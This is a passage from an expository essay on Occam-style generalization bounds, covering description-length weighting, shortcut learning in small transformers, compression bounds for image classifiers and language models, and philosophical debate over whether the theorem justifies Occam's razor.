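| Weight on the rule's length | Largest possible error |
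|---|---|
| Near 0 (perfect fit above all) | approaches 100% |
| 0.5 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 27.8% |
| 2 | 16.6% |
| 10 | 11.0% |
| √m | 10% |
| More than 10 × m | approaches 50% |

No fixed weight is enough, so the weight has to grow with the number of examples, m. It must grow more slowly than m/log m, because with too much weight on length the learner ignores the data and returns the rule with the shortest codeword. With a weight of √m, the learner no longer picks the lucky rule in the example. At 10,000 mushrooms, that rule's 4,150 bits count as 415,000, while rule 0 totals about 5,000.

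Grünwald and Langford had already shown that structural risk minimization converges to the best rule, and Zhu and Srebro note that it corresponds to a weight of roughly √m. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* describes another fix, the "Safe Bayesian" algorithm, which learns from the data how much to discount the fit. These methods work, but they lose some of the original idea's appeal. With a weight other than 1, the total is no longer the length of any message, and the reason for choosing √m comes from the statistics of random samples, not from coding.

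The first row of the table is consistent with Manoj and Srebro, whose learner also fits perfectly but has an error of at most 27.8%, because their learner uses a programming language. The table covers every prefix code, including the numbered list of features, where the only way to fit noisy labels may be a rule with a very large number. A programming language can express "the true rule, with these flips" in few bits, so the shortest program that fits can't be much longer than that description.

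### The shortest rule can be a shortcut

Reweighting doesn't address the second assumption, that later inputs come from the training distribution. If the distribution changes, but no kind of mushroom is more than r times as common in the new forest as in the old one, the error in the new forest is at most r times as large. This bound doesn't cover mushrooms that never occurred in the old forest.

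Yang and colleagues show that a preference for short rules can then do harm. They define a *shortcut* as a rule that agrees with the target on all the training inputs and has a shorter description. In one of their examples, the target accepts a string if it consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones, such as 01 or 000111. The training set contains every string of up to four bits, all correctly labelled. Only two of these 31 strings, 01 and 0011, are in the target's pattern, so a program can simply list them:

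`def f(x):return x in('01','0011')`

This takes 33 characters. A program for the full pattern, written just as compactly, takes 44:

`def f(x):n=len(x)//2;return''<x=='0'*n+'1'*n`

The shortest-description learner will therefore return the list, or something even shorter, rather than the second program. The list rejects 000111 and every longer string in the pattern. If the training set included all strings of up to six bits, the list would grow to 42 characters and would still be shorter. With all strings of up to eight bits, the list would need 53 characters, and the general program would be shorter.

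The theorem covers only the training distribution, so none of this violates it. The list has zero error on strings of up to four bits, so drawing more such strings can't reveal its errors on longer ones.

A narrower language can rule out some shortcuts, which reverses the earlier finding that a more general language does little harm. Suppose only part of each input matters, and one learner reads the whole input while another reads only the relevant part. Yang and colleagues prove that if the first learner finds a strictly shorter rule than the second, that rule must use irrelevant information. For some training input that the rule gets right, it gives a different answer when given only the relevant part. Otherwise, the second learner could have used the same rule, and would have returned one at least as short.

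### Testing a model beyond its training length

To test whether this happens in practice, Yang and colleagues trained small language models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with all arithmetic modulo 10. Here double(2) is 4, its square is 16, which is 6 modulo 10, and adding 1 gives 7. The models write out each step of the calculation in a *trace*. Some functions call themselves repeatedly, so a short expression can have a very long trace.

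They again compared the standard model, which reads the whole trace so far, with the recursive model, which reads only its current subtask. Both had the same six-layer design with about 10 million parameters and trained on the same expressions, whose traces were at most 595 tokens long. Training continued until both got at least 99% of held-out expressions within that limit right. They then tested both models on expressions that also included longer traces.

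| Trace length, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Standard model | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 6.2% | 95.7% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The two models perform equally well within the training length. At twice that length, the standard model is about as accurate as guessing a digit. The recursive model's accuracy declines only on the longest traces, partly because some of their subtasks are longer than any in training. Without the expressions that contain those subtasks, its accuracy in the last row is 85.0%.

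Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these results alone don't show that the standard model learned a shortcut. Another, more mundane explanation is that the standard model had little or no training on positions far beyond the training length. Both models learn a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, but the recursive model restarts its position count with every subtask, so it rarely reaches an unfamiliar position.

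A second experiment largely avoids this problem by planting a shortcut in the training data. In one version, the expression is add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long calculation with result z. During training, Y always makes the final answer equal z. If z is 3, for example, squaring twice gives 81, which counts as 1, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. The standard model has z in its trace and can copy it, but the recursive model has only the 1 and the 2 for the final addition. In the test, Y is random. If Y is 5, the right answer is 6, but a model that copies z will still answer 3.

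Yang and colleagues built six such tasks and tested each with 300 expressions that broke the link. The standard model had scored at least 99.7% on every task when the link held.

| Planted shortcut | Standard model: correct | Standard model: followed the shortcut | Recursive model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a result from deep in the calculation | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Copy a hidden intermediate digit | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
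| Add the first three intermediate results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Add the last three intermediate results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Add the positions where a result is 0 | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Check whether the answer is at an even or odd position | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

The answers in the last row are true or false, so guessing would be right half the time. A model can score 9.7% only by consistently using a pattern that now predicts the wrong answer.

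The experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, because gradient training doesn't search for the shortest rule, and nobody measured how many bits either model's rule would take. Some of the planted shortcuts, such as adding up the positions of zeros, don't look simpler than the intended addition. The recursive model's advantage also depends on the right information being hidden from it. Yang and colleagues left out variants in which the two numbers in the final addition revealed z, because the recursive model could learn the same shortcut from them.

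## What the bound says about large neural networks

The models in the last experiment had about 10 million parameters, and many language models have thousands of times as many. The simplest way to turn a network into a codeword is to write down all its parameters, or *weights*. A billion weights of 16 bits each take 16 billion bits. At epsilon = 0.05, the realizable formula requires about 222 billion independent examples.

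Even this is too optimistic for language. The text so far rarely determines the next token, so no model has zero error. The agnostic bound with a gap of 0.05 requires ten times as many examples, 2.2 trillion.

Training sets can contain trillions of tokens, but the tokens in a document aren't independent. An article that mentions mushrooms in its first sentence will probably mention them in its second. The forager had the same problem when she picked ten near-identical mushrooms from each clump. Whole documents drawn at random from a collection are independent, but there are far fewer of them. OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that researchers often use, has about 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents.

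If we count every weight at full precision, the bound is vacuous for almost any large network. It can still be useful if the network, or one that behaves much like it, has a far shorter description.

### How to shorten a network

The Occam bound holds however the learner found its hypothesis, so researchers can train a network in any way that leads to a short codeword, as long as they fix the code before they see the data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022).

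They begin with random starting weights, which a computer generates from a fixed seed. The seed is part of the description language, so these weights add nothing to the codeword. In ordinary training every weight can move freely, but here

weights = starting weights + P × w,

where w is a short list of numbers and P is a fixed random matrix, also generated from the seed, that turns this list into a change for every weight. Training adjusts only w. Anyone who has the seed can rebuild the whole network from w.

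Next, they round each number in w to one of a few levels and continue training, so that both the numbers and the levels adapt to the rounding. They then encode the list with arithmetic coding, which uses about log2(1/f) bits for a level that occurs with frequency f. Suppose w has 4,000 numbers and seven levels, and the code averages 2.2 bits per number. The numbers take 8,800 bits, and the levels and their frequencies take another 198. Encoding the total length takes about 26 more bits and makes this a prefix code. The network takes 9,024 bits in all, just over a kilobyte.

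The last step is to put this length and the rounded network's training error into the bound. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, the agnostic bound adds 25 percentage points to the training error. For a network with 500,000 weights written out at 16 bits each, it would add more than 700 points.

A longer list w lets the network fit the data better but also lengthens the codeword. Lotfi and colleagues try several lengths and keep the one with the lowest bound. Recording the chosen length takes only a few more bits.

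### Bounds for image classifiers

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) had earlier obtained the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.28 million training photos in 1,000 categories. They used MobileNet, a network designed to be small, which takes 5.93 MiB uncompressed. They compressed it to 452 KiB by removing two thirds of its weights and rounding the rest to a short list of values. Adding a little random noise to the remaining weights hardly changes the network's predictions, so some of the information in their exact values is irrelevant. A PAC-Bayes bound takes this into account and reduces the effective length to 350 KiB.

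With 95% confidence, the error of the noisy network is at most 96.5%. This bound is non-vacuous, since a random guess among 1,000 categories is wrong 99.9% of the time, but it is far above the error of about 40% measured for the pruned network. The effective length is 2.2 bits per training photo. At that length, the square-root formula would give an error bound of over 120%. Zhou and colleagues instead used Olivier Catoni's version of the PAC-Bayes bound, which stays below 100%.

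The subspace method led to much shorter codes:

| Data | Method | Network | Coded length | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Pruning | LeNet-5 | 6.23 KB | 46% |
| MNIST | Subspace | LeNet-5 | 0.38 KB | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 categories) | Subspace | Small convolutional network | 1.2 KB | 58.2% |
| ImageNet | Pruning | MobileNet | 350 KB | 96.5% |
| ImageNet | Subspace | MobileViT | 46.3 KB | 93.5% |

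A network with a smaller error bound isn't necessarily more accurate. Catoni's formula implies that the ImageNet network in the last row, with a bound of 93.5% at 46.3 KB, gets about 73% of its training photos wrong. The MobileNet in the row above gets only 35% wrong, but its code is so much longer that its bound is worse. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives a training error of about a third, compared with a few percent for ordinary networks. These bounds therefore apply to degraded networks that people wouldn't choose for their accuracy.

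Occam bounds can distinguish learning from memorization, which counting weights can't. Large networks can fit training images perfectly even when the labels are random, in which case they learn nothing that helps on new images. The number of weights is the same with real or random labels, but the coded length differs. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten categories take 166,000 bits, or about 20 KB, and almost no such list has a much shorter description. Anyone with the images and a network that reproduces the labels can recover the list, so the network must also take at least about 20 KB, whatever the code. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, their error bound was 100% for every length of w they tried.

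Zhou and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect with pruning. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with some or all of the labels randomized could lose half their weights with almost no drop in training accuracy. With further pruning, accuracy fell faster the more random the labels were. A compression method can therefore remove a lot of redundancy from a network that has learned nothing useful, and the bound depends on the final length, not on how much was removed.

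Using part of the data to choose the prior can give much lower bounds. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on one part of the training set, then coded only the changes made with the other part. This gave bounds of 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet. These bounds are valid, but Lotfi and colleagues found that the best ones came from making almost no changes. The bound then does little more than measure the first network's error on data it hasn't seen, as an ordinary test would. It doesn't explain why that network predicts well, because the code leaves out everything the network learned from the first part.

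### Language models, one document at a time

If a language model assigns probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is log2(1/p) bits. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, chooses among 50,257 tokens, so a model that gives each one equal probability has a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

The agnostic bound requires a loss with a limited range, but this loss has no upper limit because p can be arbitrarily close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) solve this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over all tokens. If the uniform distribution gets a tenth of the weight, no token's loss can exceed 18.9 bits. The square-root term in the bound is then multiplied by the width of the loss range, about 19 bits instead of 1.

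They treat each document as one example, and its loss is the average loss over its tokens. To get a short code, they require the change to each table of weights to be the product of two thin tables, a method called LoRA. They then train the numbers in those thin tables through a short list w, as before. They call the combination SubLoRA.

For the smallest GPT-2 design, with 124 million weights, this gave a bound of 12.12 bits per token. The loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token. I estimate roughly from the formula that the code takes 100,000 to 200,000 bits, compared with 2 billion for all the weights at 16 bits each.

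The same design trained in the ordinary way had a measured loss of only 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous. Here, too, the certified model is much worse than the models people use. The ordinary model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 20, while the compressed model gives it about 1 in 1,500. Lotfi and colleagues report that the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text.

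### Counting tokens instead

The next paper in this line, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), removed the need for such extreme compression. It did so by counting every token as a data point, even though tokens depend on each other.

If we could redraw one token of the training text many times, keeping everything before it fixed, the model would have some average loss on that token. The loss on the actual token may differ from this average, but the expected difference is zero, whatever came before. Azuma's inequality shows that a long sum of such differences stays close to zero, much as it would if they were independent. The agnostic bound then holds with m equal to the number of tokens, which for OpenWebText is over a thousand times the number of documents.

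With this many examples, rounding the weights of an ordinary trained model is enough. The table includes LLaMA2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, with each weight stored in about two bits. The loss is measured on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Certified model | Example | Loss at most, bits per token | Random guessing | First guess wrong at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, SubLoRA | document | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.4% |
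| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded | token | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 774 million weights, rounded | token | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, rounded | token | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, rounded | token | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

The LLaMA2 models in the table write fluent text and are close to what people used, but they are two-bit, rounded copies of the original models. Others had already published these copies, and Lotfi and colleagues put the models' lengths and losses into the formula. The versions tuned for conversation have weaker bounds.

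To check that the bound reflects more than which words are common, the paper also computed it for Markov chains, which predict the next token by looking up the last few in a table. The best of these used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. With four previous tokens, the table became so long that the bound rose to 22.4 bits. A GPT-2 model that was also limited to four previous tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits.

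When the bound counts tokens, however, it covers only new continuations of passages in the dataset, not new passages. A passage of a thousand tokens almost never occurs twice, so strictly speaking the guarantee covers almost nothing a user will type. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow most passages, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens just by remembering the original ones. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using LLaMA2 to redraw the tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak evidence because GPT-2 came in only four sizes.

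The bounds also fail to explain why larger models usually predict better. In the table they get worse with size, because rounding weights to two bits makes the code length proportional to the number of weights. For LLaMA2 on Amber, the code length adds about one bit per token to the bound at 7 billion weights and at least three at 70 billion, an increase that outweighs the larger model's lower training loss. With SubLoRA, whose code length doesn't have to grow with the model, the bound improved slightly, from 12.12 bits at 124 million weights to 12.01 at 849 million.

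*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives bounds for models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) derives bounds from surrogate models that can be certified.

### A prompt as the hypothesis

People often handle a new task by writing a prompt for an existing model instead of training a new one. If the model was fixed before the examples arrived, it can be part of the description language, like an interpreter. The hypothesis is then only the prompt, and its length doesn't include the model's billions of weights.

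Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments contain hate speech. They measured a prompt's length by the probability that a language model gives it. They first gave that language model a short description of the task, fixed in advance, so that sensible prompts would get short codewords. Then they searched automatically for a prompt with a low bound.

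The search returned "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits, nearly as short as the forager's 23-bit rule. It was wrong on 13.1% of the training comments and 11.2% of the test comments. The reported bound on the error rate is 46.8%, with 90% confidence, from about 160 examples. The calculation omits a factor of two in the last term of the formula printed in the paper, and including it would give 61%. But that formula is a simplification, and solving the inequality behind it exactly gives 37%, so the reported bound holds.

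When the search optimized only for accuracy, it found a much longer prompt of 120 bits, which lists characteristics such as race and religion. This prompt was wrong on 8.7% of the training comments but 14.1% of the test comments, and its bound was over 100%. This pattern fits Occam's razor, but the test results are too close to establish that the shorter prompt is better.

Madras and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Akinwande and others, which used thousands of examples and obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the test error. These bounds are much closer than any of the bounds on whole networks above. They don't explain why the underlying model is so capable, because they don't cover its training.

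These guarantees also depend on the model not having seen the examples. The hate-speech dataset is publicly available, so Gemini may have trained on some of it. If it did, the guarantee does not apply.

### Counting features inside a model

Another proposal describes a language model by the concepts it uses. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, keep the model and the autoencoder fixed and vary only which dictionary features the model may use. The finite-list theorem therefore applies to the list of all possible selections.

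The bound for Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, uses 15,985 selected features out of 16,384. With 70,000 held-out sequences of 32 tokens, the loss is at most 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. That bound includes the measured loss with these features, 6.39 bits, and 6.49 bits for choosing them. For GPT-2, the bound was 14.86 bits, just below the 15.62 for random guessing.

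This term probably doesn't measure compression. Choosing which 15,985 features to use is the same as choosing which 399 to leave out, and there are far fewer ways to do that than the paper's approximation gives. A direct count reduces the term from 6.49 bits to at most 2.2. If the model can use the whole dictionary, there is only one selection and the term is zero, although the description is then no sparser.

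The rest is an ordinary test on held-out text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the fixed model gives a tighter bound. With 70,000 sequences, it limits the true loss to within about 0.1 bits of the measured loss. They argue that their version is useful because it relates the error to the model's internal structure, but the size of the term depends more on the approximation than on that structure.

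### A measure that tracks the gap without bounding it

We can also measure how much a network learned by tracking its predictions during training. Suppose the forager trains a network to classify 1,000 mushrooms and wants to send the labels to a friend who has the same mushrooms and the same training program. She sends the first 100 labels without using a network, at one bit each. Both then train a network on these labels, and she uses its predictions to encode the next 300, at half a bit each. After both train further on all 400, she sends the last 600 at 0.2 bits each. The total is 100 + 150 + 120 = 370 bits.

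Suppose the final network, trained on all 1,000 examples, could encode the same labels in 20 bits. The difference of 350 bits is the *prequential regret*, the extra bits the forager sent because the network was still learning. Her friend can now train the final network even though she never sent him its weights, so those extra bits must have contained information about the weights.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, by Lincen Yang and others at Leiden, turns this intuition into a theorem. On average, the regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code suited to the weights this training procedure tends to produce. The theorem assumes that the network fits its training labels well without simply memorizing them, a condition Yang and colleagues can't check directly.

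The experiments compared the regret with the *generalization gap*, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different depths and settings, the correlation between regret and gap was 0.92, whether the gap was measured in loss or in error. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08 for the two measures. The results were similar for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 categories. Three of these networks had a negative regret because they fitted even their training data badly.

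A high correlation helps us compare networks, but it doesn't bound the error of any one of them. If we multiplied every regret by 1,000, the correlation would stay at 0.92, but any bound that used the regret as a description length would become vacuous.

The paper derives bounds on the test error from the regret, for a fixed pool of examples split at random into a training set and a test set. The proof uses a code that must specify which examples were in the training set. With 1,000 examples in each set, this takes about 1,994 bits, more than listing every yes-or-no label in the test set would take. As a result, the bound allows a test error of 100% even if the regret is zero. The same is true for every other size of the two sets and for the paper's version for randomized training. The regret tracks the gap well in these experiments, but these theorems don't guarantee anything about the gap.

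### Training a transformer to be short

Each of the codes for weights described so far exploits certain patterns, such as repeated values, and misses others. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* looks for a code that captures every pattern in the weights of *transformers*, the networks behind most language models. The paper calls a family of codes *asymptotically optimal* if, given enough layers and enough room for input, it describes every rule in at most a constant number of bits more than the rule's shortest program.

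To prove that such codes exist, the paper constructs a transformer whose weights act as an interpreter. The program goes into extra tokens before the input, and the codeword is as long as the program. As with other universal languages, the constant can be large compared with the length of a short rule.

Gradient descent can't easily search a code that contains only translated programs, so the paper also constructs one that covers ordinary weights. In this code, groups of weights share a prior that has several peaks and adapts during training. Weights that cluster tightly around a few values take few bits, and weights that make no difference take almost none. The paper proves that this code is also asymptotically optimal. Training then minimizes the total number of bits needed for the weights and the labels, as in a two-part code.

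The experiment used parity, which gradient training failed to learn in an earlier section when the rule depended on ten unknown bits. Here the rule depends on every bit, and the test strings are longer than the training strings. The researchers trained two transformers from random weights, one in the usual way and one with the new objective. They started a third from weights compiled from a short program for parity.

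| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit the labels | | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Short description | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Short description | 870 | 100% | 100% |

For a hypothesis of 870 bits, the realizable formula requires 12,153 examples at epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01. For 2.8 million bits, it requires about 39 million. (The last column is outside the guarantee, because the longer strings don't come from the training distribution.)

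The objective strongly favours the compiled weights, but training from random weights did not come close to them. To find out why, the researchers trained a two-layer network on an even simpler task, copying its input, and training again failed to find the short solution. The peaks of the prior had merged into one broad peak, so clustering the weights around a few values no longer saved bits. The paper suggests looking for training methods that prevent this, or for other codes.

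It also calculates that a transformer with shared layers and a prompt made of ordinary tokens can come close to the ideal length. The codeword is then longer than the program by only a constant plus the logarithm of the maximum prompt length. The learner would search for a short text instead of billions of weights, but the number of possible texts still grows exponentially with their length.

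## Does the theorem justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor, usually credited to the medieval theologian William of Ockham, is the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether anything besides convenience supports it. Simple theories are easier to remember and use, but that is no reason to think they are accurate.

The Occam bound looks like such a reason. Blumer and colleagues presented it that way in the 1987 paper *Occam's Razor*. Kearns and Vazirani, in their chapter *Occam's Razor*, call the result a "formal justification of the Occam principle, albeit in a restricted setting". Their argument can be set out in four steps:

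1. A rule with a short description is simple.
2. A short rule that fits enough examples probably predicts well.
3. We want rules that predict well.
4. Therefore, among the rules that fit, we should prefer the simple ones.

Step 2 is the theorem, so it holds whenever the theorem's conditions are met. Step 1 is shakier, because the forager can give any rule she likes a one-bit codeword by choosing a suitable language. Kearns and Vazirani only suppose step 1 ("if we equate" simplicity with succinctness).

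Even if we grant the first three steps, the fourth doesn't follow. It compares simple rules with other rules, but the theorem only puts an upper limit on each rule's error, and a high limit isn't evidence of a high error. For example, the 32-bit cut-off for cap widths needed only 93 mushrooms, although the bound based on its length was 536. The argument therefore also needs the premise that rules that aren't simple can't have an equally good guarantee.

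### Few rules or simple rules

The counting proof uses only the number of rules on the list, so it does not depend on the rules being simple. Judea Pearl, who studied the connection between simplicity and credibility in 1978, had already noticed this. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, quotes his remark that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis". Pearl would have got the same results with any other set containing the same number of hypotheses.

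The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a deliberately absurd example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). Number all possible rules in order of length. If the forager has n mushrooms, she considers only the rules whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than n. There are roughly n/ln n such primes, so the union bound on the probability that a rule with error above q fits the whole basket is about

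(n/ln n) × (1 - q)^n.

The first factor grows slowly and the second shrinks exponentially, so with enough mushrooms she can make the bound as small as she likes. For an error of 5% with 99% confidence, she needs 165 mushrooms, since there are 38 primes up to 165 and (ln 38 + ln 100)/0.05 is 164.9. The list gets longer as she collects more mushrooms, but the proof still holds because it requires only that the list not depend on which mushrooms she collects.

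Nearly all of these rules are monstrous. Rule number N takes at least about log2(N) bits to write out, so the list begins like this:

| Prime m | Bits to write out the rule, at least | Examples from the length formula | Examples as one of 38 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 165 |
| 3 | 42 | about 700 | 165 |
| 5 | 7,256 | about 100,000 | 165 |
| 7 | 2.3 million | 32 million | 165 |
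| 11 | 990 billion | 14 trillion | 165 |

The rule for m = 163 has more than 10^361 bits, too many for any computer to store. If it fit 165 mushrooms, it would have the same guarantee as the rule for m = 3. Shalizi adds that an equally sparse random set of rules would do as well as the primes. He concludes that the proof depends on simple rules being few, not on their being simple.

### Every small set is a language

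A good reply is that a list of 38 rules is itself a description language, in which six bits are enough to name any rule. For this reason, Kearns and Vazirani treat small classes and short descriptions as equivalent ideas. A short string can represent a typical member of a small class, while a typical member of a large class needs a long one. Ming Li, a co-author of *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, gave much the same reply in a mailing-list thread (Leuenberger, 2024, *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*). He wrote that if a method favours a few "complex" hypotheses, their Kolmogorov complexity must be low because there are so few of them.

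For the prime-numbered rules, Li's reply is right even in an ordinary programming language. The expression `163**163**163` has 13 characters. Put it after a fixed piece of code that converts a number into the rule with that number, and the result is a short program for a rule of over 10^361 bits. (It would never finish running, but description length takes no account of that.)

Shalizi's random set is a harder case. Suppose the forager picks 38 of the 10,000-bit rules at random and writes them in a notebook before she enters the forest. With the notebook, she can name any of them in six bits. In Python, almost all of them take about 10,000 bits, because a program that refers to the notebook has to contain it, but the 165 mushrooms are still enough.

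The reply shows that rules from a small set are short in some language, which is all the theorem requires. But being short in some language doesn't make a rule simple in any sense a scientist would recognise. The four-step argument uses "short" in two ways. Step 2 holds for any language fixed in advance, including the notebook, but step 1 is plausible only for languages we already find natural.

### Anti-Occam algorithms

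The philosopher Daniel Herrmann turned the scarcity objection into a rival theorem in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). An Occam algorithm searches only the C simplest hypotheses, for some number C, while Herrmann's *anti-Occam algorithm* searches only the C most complex ones. Both consider the same number of hypotheses, so both require the same sample size, and by the reasoning of the four steps we ought to prefer complex hypotheses.

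The forager has 9,921 conjunctions with at most three conditions, and the finite-list theorem requires 277 mushrooms for a list of that length. (An earlier figure of 314 came from a rougher count.) An anti-Occam forager could instead list 9,921 of the conjunctions that use all twenty questions, and she would also need 277 mushrooms. But each of her rules accepts exactly one of the million possible kinds of mushroom. Once her basket contains two different kinds of edible mushroom, none of her rules fits, so the theorem's guarantee applies to none of them.

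Herrmann recognizes that an anti-Occam algorithm can return a hypothesis only if one of the C most complex is close enough to the target to fit the data, so the hypotheses in the class have to resemble each other. He argues that Occam algorithms also tacitly rely on this "similarity property", and that it explains most of their success. He reasons that a learner doesn't know the target, so it can't know that the target is among the C simplest hypotheses.

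Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reject this part of the argument. The definition of an Occam algorithm limits the hypothesis's length to a bound that depends on the target's length and is never below it. The hypotheses counted therefore always include the target, and no similarity is needed. This seems right, as long as the target has a description in the language. With an anti-Occam algorithm, the target is not guaranteed to be among the hypotheses counted.

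They also argue that anti-Occam algorithms are not well defined in general. Anyone can lengthen a program by adding a useless line, so no rule has a longest program and there is no set of the C longest programs. We could count only the shortest program for each rule, but finding it is NP-hard for some classes.

Suppose we ignore that difficulty and make sure the target is on the anti-Occam list. If the forager knows only that her target takes more than 23 bits, she has to include every rule longer than that. This leaves out only a few million of the 2^1,048,576 ways to label the possible mushrooms, and the formula gives a sample size of 14.5 million examples. For a target of at most 23 bits, the list of short rules requires 411 examples. Keinath-Esmail and Louis show that, in general, the sample size for such a list of long rules grows exponentially with the number of questions.

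In a comment later added to his note, Shalizi sympathizes with much of the response but doubts that it is fair to call anti-Occam algorithms ill-defined. They seem to him well defined but dependent on the representation, as the original Occam algorithms are. He is clearly right for a finite class with one codeword per rule, like the forager's numbered list, but the objection that anti-Occam algorithms are ill-defined still holds for the class of all programs.

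Keinath-Esmail and Louis do agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no epistemic justification for the razor, meaning no reason to think a simple hypothesis is more likely to be accurate. They construct their own version of Shalizi's example, in which we somehow know that the target's number is a prime from one particular sequence, multiplied by a digit of a value of the Riemann zeta function. A learner that searched only those numbers would do very well, but without that knowledge nobody would have a reason to search them.

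In their view, description length lets a learner search without such knowledge. Lengths start at zero, so the learner can try the shortest hypotheses first and raise the length limit until it reaches the target. They call this a pragmatic advantage and say that another whole-number measure with an obvious minimum would work just as well.

That is almost true, but each level must also contain only finitely many hypotheses. Shalizi asks why we should choose the simplest theory rather than the one whose statement has the fewest occurrences of the letter "e". Infinitely many statements contain no "e", so a learner that used this measure alone would never get past the first level. We can fix this by taking the prefix code for Python and adding ten bits to a program's length for each "e". The lengths only increase, so they still satisfy the Kraft inequality, and the theorem holds. The forager's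 line of Python has three e's, so the number of mushrooms required rises from 6,012 to 6,428. The theorem gives no reason to reject this language, except that it requires slightly more examples for rules that need the letter.

Herrmann also complained that the implication runs in an uninteresting direction, and that it would be more impressive if every learnable class had an Occam algorithm. Board and Pitt's partial converse, which Keinath-Esmail strengthened, comes close to showing this for classes closed under exception lists. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis don't count the converse as a justification either, because it shows only that such a class has an Occam algorithm, not that the algorithm does better than other learners.

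They suggest that the philosophical passages in the 1987 paper were "decorative prose", which specialists know not to take literally. Their evidence includes a 1992 paper co-written by Warmuth, which doesn't mention simplicity and describes an Occam algorithm as one that picks from a "small" class. This may be true of the original paper, but it is harder to believe of Kearns and Vazirani, who explain at some length why science needs accurate predictions and not only compact summaries, then present the theorem as the link between the two.

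### Truth and prediction

Step 3 of the argument is that we want rules that predict well. Shalizi objects that Occam's razor is about finding the truth, a different aim that sometimes conflicts with prediction. Suppose a plant's growth depends on a hundred properties of the soil, and a botanist has measured only fifty plants. If she fits a model with all hundred properties, she will mostly fit chance variation. A model with the three most important properties will probably predict better, even though she knows it is false.

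A rule can also predict well but be a poor guide to action. Suppose 2% of the mushrooms in the forest have gills and grow on wood, and one in twenty of those smells of almonds. The rule "gills and wood" is then wrong about only 0.1% of all mushrooms. But if the forager eats only the mushrooms the rule accepts, one in twenty of them will be inedible. By acting on the rule, she has changed the distribution her mushrooms come from. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, whose objections Sterkenburg discusses, argues more generally that learning theory's guarantees concern "passive prediction", whereas we use our beliefs to decide what to do.

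The bound also counts all mistakes equally, although eating a poisonous mushroom is much worse than leaving a good one behind. A learner can use a different measure of error, but a preference for short rules doesn't help her choose it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) raises a broader doubt, that the razor has no evident relevance to policy choices and other decisions.

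The theorem is about prediction on a fixed distribution. That isn't a flaw, but it limits what the theorem could justify. If Occam's razor is supposed to be a way of finding the true theory, even a sound argument for accurate prediction supports only a weaker claim.

### What a defender can still claim

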